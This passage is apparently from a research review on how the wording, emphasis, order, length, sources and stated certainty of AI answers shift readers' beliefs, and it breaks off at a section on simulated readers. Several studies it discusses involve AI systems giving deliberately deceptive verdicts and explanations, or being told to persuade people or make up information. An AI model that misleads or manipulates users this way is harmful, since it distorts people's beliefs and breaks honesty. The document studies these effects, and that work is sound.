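Most of the variation in readers' final beliefs existed before they read anything, and measuring their beliefs beforehand lets researchers remove it. If this prior measure has a correlation of $\rho$ with the outcome, using it multiplies the number of readers needed by $1 - \rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, and about 290 readers per group are enough. That correlation is realistic for a framing experiment, since the precision gains Jordan and colleagues report for genetically modified food imply values between roughly 0.73 and 0.83.

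If asking first also shrinks the effect by a fifth, $d$ falls to 0.112 and the experiment needs about 450 readers per group, still far fewer than 800. The two designs need the same number of readers when the correlation is 0.6, so the after-only design may be better on an unfamiliar subject, where people's first answers are mostly guesses.

Researchers can save even more by showing each person several versions, as the experiment on detail and confidence did. The risk is carryover, where one version affects how people respond to the next. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, analyse the case in which half of the participants see version A first and the other half see version B first. Averaging the two rounds gives

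$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect of A compared with B and $\delta$ is the average carryover from B minus the average carryover from A. Suppose the benefit-first answer really raises belief in Drug X by 3 points compared with the harm-first one. If people who read the benefit-first answer first carry 2 extra points into the second round, and those who read the harm-first answer first carry −2, then $\delta$ is −4 and the estimate is only 1 point. If both groups carried over the same amount, there would be no bias.

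A statistical test for carryover is a poor safeguard because it has less power than the test for the effect. Liu and Zhang recommend arguing from the subject matter that carryover should be equal, and reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. That argument is very implausible when two answers are about the same drug. It is more plausible when each answer concerns a different claim, although people who see a run of correct answers may still learn to trust the next one.

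### Guessing the purpose, or not paying attention

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their replies to fit. Someone who has just read that Drug X doubles the risk of bleeding, and is then asked about the drug's dangers, may give the reply the researchers seem to want. If readers of both answers do this, the gap between the groups grows even though nobody's belief has changed.

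Researchers can limit this uncertainty by deliberately creating demand. They tell some participants that they expect high responses and others that they expect low ones, and the average response without demand lies between the two groups' averages. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) applied the method to 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest for most purposes, but almost as large as the $d$ of 0.14 in the calculation above.

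More direct tests are reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling participants the experiment's purpose did not change the effects. Costello and colleagues told some participants in their first experiment that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for the other participants. That difference is not significant, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design normally deals with them.

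The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises a less comforting explanation, that participants can't act on a hypothesis they never noticed. Inattention also shrinks the measured effect. If a fifth of participants skip the text, a true $d$ of 0.175 will appear as 0.14. Researchers can screen out careless participants, but they should do so before random assignment, because a comprehension check given afterwards may remove different kinds of people from each group. The experiment on detail and confidence excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims. Since the AI was always right about those claims, this may have removed some of the people it influenced least.

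### Paying for honest probabilities

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can pay participants according to how accurate their stated probabilities are, but they have to choose the formula carefully because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 70% chance that a second trial will confirm the benefit of Drug X, and she is paid a dollar minus the distance between her stated probability and the result (1 if the trial confirms it, 0 if not). She earns 58 cents on average if she says 70%, but 70 cents if she says 100%.

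A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. The quadratic rule pays

$$1 - (y - p)^2$$

dollars, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is the result. If her real belief is $q$, her average payment is $1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. Saying 70% now earns 79 cents on average and saying 100% still earns 70.

The rule removes the motive to exaggerate, but it gives people little reason to report small shifts carefully. Misstating a belief by 10 points costs one cent on average, and misstating it by 3 points costs less than a tenth of a cent. People who dislike risk may also report a number closer to 50%, because an answer of 50% guarantees 75 cents. Scoring rules don't work for attitudes, or for beliefs that can never be checked, such as whether Drug X would do one particular patient more good than harm.

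### Asking again weeks later

The effects of AI conversations often fade, as those of news frames do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat about how Republicans think about environmental policy made Democrats warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded a week later, leaving a $d$ of about 0.15.

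The timing of the measurement can also change which text appears to work better. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that a dialogue with an AI system corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage did, but that this advantage had shrunk after two months.

The most reliable way to measure persistence is to compare the randomized groups again at follow-up. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also relates people's beliefs at follow-up to how much each person's belief changed at first. This uses more of the data but loses some of the protection against confounding that random assignment provides. If someone saw a convincing news report during the original session, the report could cause both the immediate change and the later belief, and both would be wrongly attributed to the AI.

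People who don't return are a further problem if the text affected who dropped out. Even within a single session, Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of participants from the full dialogue and 0.8% from a single-message version. When they repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, the dialogue's effect was still about 12.5 points.

Follow-ups also need many more readers. If 40% of a $d$ of 0.14 survives, the remaining effect is 0.056. Detecting it takes about 5,000 readers per group with an after-only design, or 1,800 with a prior measure that still correlates at 0.8 with the outcome. In the study of Democrats, 83.7% of participants returned after a week. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 2,150 readers per group to keep 1,800.

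## Experiments on emphasis, tone and selection of facts

The closest real counterpart to the Drug X example is an experiment about American history. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 people in the US short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The campaign led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

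The researchers preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of both accounts. One version came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a list of political survey questions with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give. After each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the replies from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

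| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default version matters most for ordinary users, because nobody asked the model for a slant. Its effect was small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step to the left and the rest not moving. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, but that is mostly because 3.47 and 3.57 happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

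The estimate is also imprecise. With about 480 readers per version, the 95% interval for the default version's d runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27. An experiment of this size would detect a true d of 0.14 only about 58% of the time, so the estimate may well be too high.

### Liberal, moderate and conservative readers

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. A small effect can easily be significant across all readers but not within each group. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 160 readers per version, and a difference would need to be about 0.15 points to reach significance. A true effect of 0.10 points in every group would be significant only about a quarter of the time.

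The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. How much this counts against the overall result depends on which effect sizes the analysis treated as plausible. If it gave most weight to large effects, a small real effect would fit "no effect" better than "some effect". The overall estimate is still the best available, but a single result this close to the threshold needs replication.

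The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. Perhaps liberals and moderates resisted a summary that went against their views, although conservatives didn't resist the liberal one. Shu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-4o wrote a less effective conservative text because the instruction conflicted with its own leanings. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a version in which conservative historians wrote the conservative summaries could.

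### Clearer writing or a different frame?

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) describe what appears to be the same experiment, run in spring 2024, and give more detail about the texts. They lightly edited the Wikipedia articles to match the length of the AI summaries, and tested readers on three facts about each event, chosen so that every version included them. They told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written the text.

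Readers of the default AI summaries did better on the quiz than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48), an effect more than three times as large as the one on opinions. The AI summaries tended to have shorter sentences and scored as easier to read on two standard formulas. The default summaries therefore differ from the Wikipedia articles in clarity as well as in any political frame, which is another case of bundled features. A reader who properly understands why the students were protesting may sympathize with them more, even if the account has no slant.

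Comparing the liberal and conservative summaries avoids most of this problem. The same model wrote both, and readers of both scored higher on the quiz than the Wikipedia readers, yet the two groups' average opinions were 0.31 points apart (a d of about 0.4). Clearer writing alone can't explain why one summary moved people to the left of the Wikipedia readers and the other moved them to the right. This is the experiment's best evidence that the way an AI system tells a story affects opinions. But it comes from deliberately slanted summaries, and the evidence about what ordinary users get is weaker.

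Even the liberal and conservative summaries may not contain the same facts. Because of the quiz, they must share three facts about each event, but the rest could differ. One summary of the strike might mention low wages and the other the cost to the city, and both could be true. Readers' opinions would then differ partly because they learned different facts, not only because the summaries had different emphases. Neither article's main text explains how the researchers checked the summaries' accuracy or slant.

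The choice of baseline also matters. Karell and colleagues stress that they don't consider any source "unbiased", including Wikipedia. The gap of 0.10 doesn't show which of the two texts moved people, because no group gave opinions without reading anything. Shu and colleagues found that the model's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, even with a simpler instruction, but they measured readers' opinions for only two events.

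The researchers also set the model to give its most predictable output and used a single text for each version of each event, so the experiment rests on eight texts. GPT-4o might have written a noticeably different default summary under ordinary settings, and newer models might also write different ones.

The researchers deliberately chose two obscure events. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell said that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already hold strong views about them. Karell called the effects modest but thought they might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot. But the experiment measured opinions only once, straight after reading, and the effects might never add up to much if they fade between uses.

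### One claim in six wordings

History summaries are long enough for facts to slip in or out unnoticed. An experiment on single sentences gives researchers more control over content. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, built a dataset called FrameRef from 191,817 factual claims that earlier researchers had already checked against Wikipedia. A language model rewrote each claim in five ways:

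- authoritative, which attributes it to an unnamed expert or institution
- consensus, which presents it as widely accepted
- emotional
- sensationalist
- prestige, which associates it with high status

A second model checked whether each rewrite still made the same claim, and rejected 8% of them.

To test whether the wordings affect people, the researchers had 120 participants each judge 20 claims, drawn from a set of 20 true and 20 false ones, for a total of 2,400 judgements. Participants couldn't look anything up and never saw the same claim in two wordings. They accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. The wording had a statistically significant effect on whether they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but not true ones (p = 0.23).

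The effect on false claims is small. The acceptance rate for each wording typically differed from the 55% average by about five percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference of about three. The test treats the judgements as independent, although ten people judged each sentence and each person judged 20 sentences. Accounting for this could strengthen or weaken the result, and a 7% reduction in the test statistic would make it non-significant.

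De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing mainly affects the acceptance of false claims. But they don't report a test of whether the effect on false claims differs from the effect on true ones, and the two may be similar in size. The result for true claims is the useful one for accurate AI answers. The experiment found no reliable effect on those claims, but it didn't rule out a modest one.

They also report that framing effects appeared only among people who said they knew the topic well, which seems to conflict with Karell's view that framing works best on unfamiliar subjects. However, they tested whether people accepted false claims more than half the time, not whether the new wording changed that rate. People familiar with the topic accepted 66% of false claims in the original wording, so a high rate for a rewritten claim isn't evidence that the rewriting caused it.

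Even with single sentences, the rewrites changed the content slightly. One original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional rewrite calls Texas "the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist" and leaves out Dallas, so it would be true even if he had been born in Houston, which would make the original false. The authoritative rewrite adds that a "widely recognized authority" supports the claim. This gives the reader a new reason to believe it, and when the claim is false, the authority probably doesn't exist.

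### Summaries that drop the caveats

Leaving information out of an AI answer can affect readers more than rewording it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment by Abeer Alessa and colleagues, presented in December 2025. In it, 70 people read either customers' reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The university says people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%.

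This is a d of about 0.9 by the conversion used earlier for the disease problem, far larger than any effect in the history experiment. But the researchers chose reviews whose summaries had changed the framing drastically, for example from negative to positive. Across the six models tested, three of them small, 26.5% of summaries changed the sentiment of the review. If every one of those changes raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect would be about 8 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the chosen examples were extreme and some summaries may make a review sound worse.

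The summaries also left out nuances that appeared further down in the reviews, so their readers had less information as well as a different impression. If a summary omits that a headlamp's battery fails after a month, the shopper lacks that fact rather than giving it too little weight. A summary that turns a negative review into a positive one has arguably misreported it. The experiment shows that AI summaries can change what people plan to buy, but it doesn't cleanly compare two accurate texts.

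### Wrong verdicts and the reasons given for them

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines AI answers that were plainly wrong. The experiment helps show how much of an answer's influence comes from its conclusion and how much from the argument around it.

In the main part of this preregistered experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". Another group also saw an explanation that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written when prompted to complete a sentence such as "This is false because…". Everyone received some honest feedback, with the correct verdict, and some deceptive feedback, with the wrong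 one.

Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regression gives the average final ratings:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The verdict affected belief more than the explanation did. Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive one without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation to the deceptive verdict moved the ratings a further 0.25 points in each case, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Danry and colleagues report a much larger coefficient for true headlines, −0.72, but it measures the difference between two differences, not the extra fall in belief. In a parallel experiment with 610 people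 that used trivia statements, explanations did not significantly add to the effect of a deceptive verdict.

As the paper's title states, deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Ratings of headlines changed by an average of 0.68 points after deceptive explanations and 0.39 after honest ones. But this difference could appear even if the two kinds of explanation were equally persuasive, because people who already doubt a false headline can change their ratings only a little when an honest system agrees with them, and a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this comparison.

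None of this is framing as defined here, because every deceptive explanation argued for a false verdict. But some explanations could have misled people without containing a false sentence. The researchers imagine an AI system defending the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It might truthfully say that vaccine makers use freeze-drying and let the reader infer that this causes huge emissions. The argument is logically invalid, since the premise can be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise, so only the invalid explanations could have misled people using only true statements.

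Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations by logical validity. Readers believed false headlines about 0.23 points less after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference. It might therefore be harder to mislead people with true statements than with false ones, at least when the conclusion is itself false. The evidence for this is thin, because invalid explanations can also contain false statements, and because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones were about different headlines.

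The honest and deceptive explanations might also have differed in style. The researchers compared their word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, and found no significant differences. But with 28 explanations of each kind, the comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.75 standard deviations or more.

### What the experiments held fixed

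The sizes in this table are approximate, and the last column gives Cohen's d except where it states otherwise.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-4o and Wikipedia (Shu and colleagues) | Events, length, three facts per event | Author, readability, perhaps other facts | 0.14 |
| Liberal and conservative GPT-4o (Shu and colleagues) | Events, three facts per event, author | Perhaps other facts | 0.4 |
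| Six wordings of a false claim (De Lima and colleagues) | The main claim, in most cases | Added sources, dropped details | 5 percentage points from the average |
| Reviews and their summaries (UC San Diego) | The product | Facts, tone, author | 0.9 |
| Deceptive verdict with and without an explanation (Danry and colleagues) | Headline and verdict | An added argument, so also length | 0.2 |

The effect was largest in the comparison that held the least constant, and among the smallest in the experiment that controlled content most tightly. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of framing comes from differences in information. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also measured different things. A stated plan to buy a radio is probably easier to change than an opinion about strikes, and the UC San Diego researchers picked their examples for being extreme.

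A single experiment could measure the effects of omission and emphasis separately by adding a third version of the text. Suppose one group reads the benefit-first answer about Drug X, another reads the harm-first answer, and a third reads the benefit-first answer without the sentence about bleeding. If their average beliefs in the drug are 56, 47 and 62, leaving out that sentence raises belief by 6 points, while changing which outcome the answer emphasizes changes it by 9. The researchers should also ask each group how many people in a hundred have a serious bleed. If the third group's guesses are much too low, missing information probably explains at least part of the 6-point rise.

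## Experiments on order, length, sources and stated certainty

Two AI answers can present the same facts with the same emphasis and still differ in where they appear on a page, how long they are, whether they link to sources and how sure they sound. An experimenter can move a summary down a page without changing its wording, but making an answer longer normally adds content.

### Where the summary appears on the page

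Google and other search engines often put an AI summary above the ordinary results. Psychologists would expect this position to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one gets, and the primacy effect, the tendency to remember best what came first. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,004 US adults.

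Each participant looked at a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Pages on the same topic showed the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary of the results, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written each summary with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The remaining participants, the control group, saw no summary. Participants then reported, on six-point scales, their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it and their view of a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk.

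The table gives the effects as Cohen's d. Positive numbers mean movement towards the benefit side, and bold marks the statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | **0.25** | **−0.27** | 0.10 | **−0.17** |
| Intention | 0.09 | **−0.21** | 0.08 | −0.11 |
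| Policy view | 0.04 | **−0.23** | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues tested the harm and benefit summaries together and conclude that the presence of a summary affected all three outcomes. When the two kinds are considered separately, only the harm summaries had a significant effect on intentions and policy views. However, the two effects did not differ significantly in size, so this is not good evidence that harms persuade better than benefits.

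Comparing readers who saw a summary with those who saw none mixes the effect of framing with the effect of information. The summaries contained nothing that wasn't already on the page, but someone who skimmed the results may have learned a fact only because it was in the summary. Comparing the two kinds of summary separates these effects better, because both groups read 100 words drawn from the same results. Their average attitudes were 0.77 points apart, a d of about 0.52. However, both summaries were one-sided, and they selected different facts. Some pages also contained false health claims, which the researchers corrected in a debriefing, so the experiment wasn't purely a test of accurate answers.

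Placement is the best-isolated feature here because the wording stayed the same. The gap in attitudes between readers of benefit and harm summaries was about 0.97 points when the summary was at the top and 0.57 when it was in the middle. The difference of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.69, so placement affects attitudes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers detected no placement effect on intentions or policy views. However, they chose their sample size to detect effects of d = 0.2 or larger, and the estimates for intentions point in the same direction as those for attitudes, so placement may well have a small effect on intentions too.

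Participants found the summary about equally useful and trustworthy in both positions, so their opinions of it did not reflect the effect on attitudes.

Benefit summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject, which fits the view that framing works best on unfamiliar topics. But the researchers asked about familiarity after participants had seen the page, so reading it may have changed how familiar the subject felt.

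### Before or after the customer reviews

Xu and colleagues controlled the layout of the page but not the order in which people read it, which Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also controlled in *First Impressions*. Their 278 US participants each rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, on five-point scales. They rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. Random assignment determined whether the summary or the reviews came first.

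The AI summary moved attitudes toward its view by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either order, so people who read both ended up closer to the summary's view if they read the summary first.

Anchoring is one explanation. Another is that a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, while reviews add detail and personal experience to a summary. Participants may also have trusted customers more than AI. When the two sources conflicted, their views moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary.

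Negative summaries also had a much larger effect than positive ones, which the average does not show. The regression coefficients imply that a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, compared with 0.3 and 0.15 for a positive one. Perhaps the seller's description had already given people a good impression of the product, leaving little room for improvement.

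To make a negative summary of each product, the researchers reversed the judgements in a real Amazon summary, so that the camera's "fast" autofocus became slow. The two summaries therefore made different claims about the product instead of framing the same facts differently. The experiment measures the effect of the order in which people read two sources, one of which may contradict the other.

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the sources by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite happened in about 5% of cases. The researchers see this as a sign that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That is plausible, but people can reasonably call a summary unhelpful even if it influenced them, for example if later reviews contradicted it.

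Both experiments changed the position of a whole summary. The two Drug X answers differ mainly in the order of their sentences, which could have a smaller effect because a reader takes in both sentences within seconds.

### Sources and layout

Reference links tell the reader nothing more about the subject, but they suggest that someone could check the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested their effect in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants, a sample representative of US adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The researchers kept the wording of the answers the same and randomly varied what accompanied it:

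- reference links, some valid and some broken or made up
- coloured highlighting that showed how confident the model was in each passage
- a note giving the percentage of users who had found the answer helpful
- an explanation of how AI search works

Links increased people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Made-up and broken links increased both as much as valid ones did. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the page, so not everyone ignored the links, but clicking evidently didn't make people more sceptical of the bad ones.

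Highlighting reduced trust even when some of the colours marked passages in which the model had high confidence, but the reduction was larger when they marked only doubtful passages. People also trusted an answer less when the note said that few users had found it helpful than when it said that many had. The explanation of AI search made no difference on average.

All of these are effects on trust, because participants rated whether the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. They did not rate their own belief that more gun control leads to less crime.

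### Longer explanations

A longer answer might convince people because it gives more reasons, or because they take length as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of AI explanations in an experiment with 179 people. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with an AI system's answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers had no explanation and were typically nine words long. Others had a short explanation (24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). Each question appeared about equally often in each style.

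People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The evidence for the difference between short and long explanations is strong. The data were about 25 times as likely if longer explanations raise confidence as if length makes no difference.

Long explanations made participants more confident in wrong answers as well as correct ones, and did not help them tell the two apart. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers with no explanation.

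This outcome is closer to belief than Li and Aral's measure of trust. For example, if an AI system says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is right, she also thinks there is an 80% chance that Canberra is the capital. But most participants knew little about the exam questions, and people who know a subject well may pay less attention to length.

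As in the earlier experiment on detail and confidence, the longer texts also had more content, in this case extra reasons. A cleaner test would add words but no new reasons, for instance by repeating the same point. If confidence still rose, length itself would be responsible.

### The number of claims

The largest experiments on the quantity of information come from political persuasion, where researchers told AI models to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence moved agreement with a political position by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

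The researchers randomized the instruction, so that difference is its effect. They also counted the checkable claims in the conversations afterwards, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is weaker evidence that facts themselves persuade, because the researchers did not randomize the number of facts, and an instruction to use facts may also make a model write more, sound more certain or tell fewer stories.

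When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more claims, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what made the claims persuasive, though. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues later came closer to testing quantity directly. They randomly assigned some people to talk to an AI model that had to write like a human debater, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Others talked to a model without these limits, which replied almost instantly with about 294 words. The unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12, and was 4.2 points more persuasive (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Both groups' conversations had about the same number of exchanges, so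 the unrestricted model's advantage didn't come from having more of them.

At 0.3 points per claim, 25 extra claims should have added 7.5 points. The actual effect was smaller, so each further claim may add less than the one before, or the earlier association may have been partly due to something else. The restriction also changed the length and speed of replies along with the number of claims. A slow reply gives people time to think of objections, which could account for some of the difference.

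Even so, the number of claims in a text predicted its effect on readers well. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers analysed the numbers of claims and words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This suggests that auditors who compare how much of an answer supports each side should count claims instead of words. But each persuader argued for only one side, and the relationship might not hold for an answer that presents both.

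Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may persuade people a little, a larger number of claims may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation would fit Chong and Druckman's finding that a strong argument matters more than a frequent one.

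These effects are probably larger than those of ordinary answers, because the models were trying to persuade and, in the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Hedges and general claims

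Steyvers and colleagues varied stated certainty in the same experiment as length. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence in the answer rose with each increase in stated certainty for all three models tested.

This doesn't contradict the experiment on detail and confidence, in which emphatic wording shifted beliefs less than plain wording. The plain wording in that experiment contained no hedge, whereas "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge.

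Readers are right to become less confident after a hedge if the hedge is accurate. The models' internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Removing every hedge to make answers sound alike would therefore lose useful information.

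An answer can also sound certain without words like "sure". "Drug X halves the risk of stroke" leaves out for whom, when and in what study. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a general statement in the present tense without a word like "some" or "most". The next sentence of the benefit-first answer, "In a five-year trial, 1% of people taking it had a stroke", is in the past tense and describes one study's result.

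In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, 240 of whom had graduate or professional degrees, to read 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared at random as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

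People thought the past-tense versions applied less widely than the generics, by 0.36 points, and the hedged versions by 0.30. They found the past-tense versions 0.05 points more credible than the generics and the hedged versions 0.14 points less credible. So a writer can limit a claim to the people studied without losing credibility by using the past tense instead of "might". These averages are only approximate for human readers because they include 100 responses from ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

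When the wording of a conclusion changed from generic to past tense, psychologists reduced their estimate of how widely it applied by 0.49 points more than laypeople did. A careful choice of tense may therefore have less effect on laypeople, the readers who need it most.

A credibility judgment is an opinion of the text, while a judgment of how widely a finding applies is closer to a belief about the world. But a participant who says that "statins reduce the risk" applies to all people may believe this or may only be reporting what the sentence claims. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the two. They also didn't ask what participants believed about statins beforehand or whether they would take them.

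The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52% of its responses, partly because it was direct and easy to understand. If ChatGPT-5 writes the way it answered, its users will often get the wording that people think makes the broadest claim.

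### Stories and lists

An explanation that tells a story, showing how one thing leads to another, may be easier to follow than a list of factors, and perhaps harder to question point by point. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested narrative explanations with 320 people. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. For each case, they saw an AI prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three-quarters also saw a narrative explanation of the prediction, written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

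People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The two persuasive styles produced no significant increase. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, and an exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the extra reliance came when the prediction was wrong.

People may also rely on an AI system without believing it, as when someone with no idea whether a student will pass goes along with the system but remains unconvinced. The experiment compared narratives against having no explanation, not against a list of the same factors, so the increase in reliance could come from having any explanation at all.

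Marusich and colleagues describe a closer comparison, by Martens and colleagues (2025), of narratives with the raw output of a method that scores how much each factor contributed to a prediction. General users found the narratives more convincing in 93% of cases. People who read the narratives understood the model's reasoning much better, but they did not agree with its decisions any more often.

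## Language models as simulated readers

A framing experiment can require thousands of people to compare one pair of answers, and a company may want to compare hundreds of pairs. Researchers have therefore tried replacing people with simulated readers, which are language models prompted or trained to respond like human readers. Running a thousand simulated readers costs little and takes minutes. They are only useful for measuring framing if a change in the text changes their answers about as much as it changes people's.

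### How to build one

In an early version of the method, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had a language model complete the records of classic experiments, such as Milgram's study of obedience, for many different participants. To compare the two Drug X answers today, a researcher might do the following:

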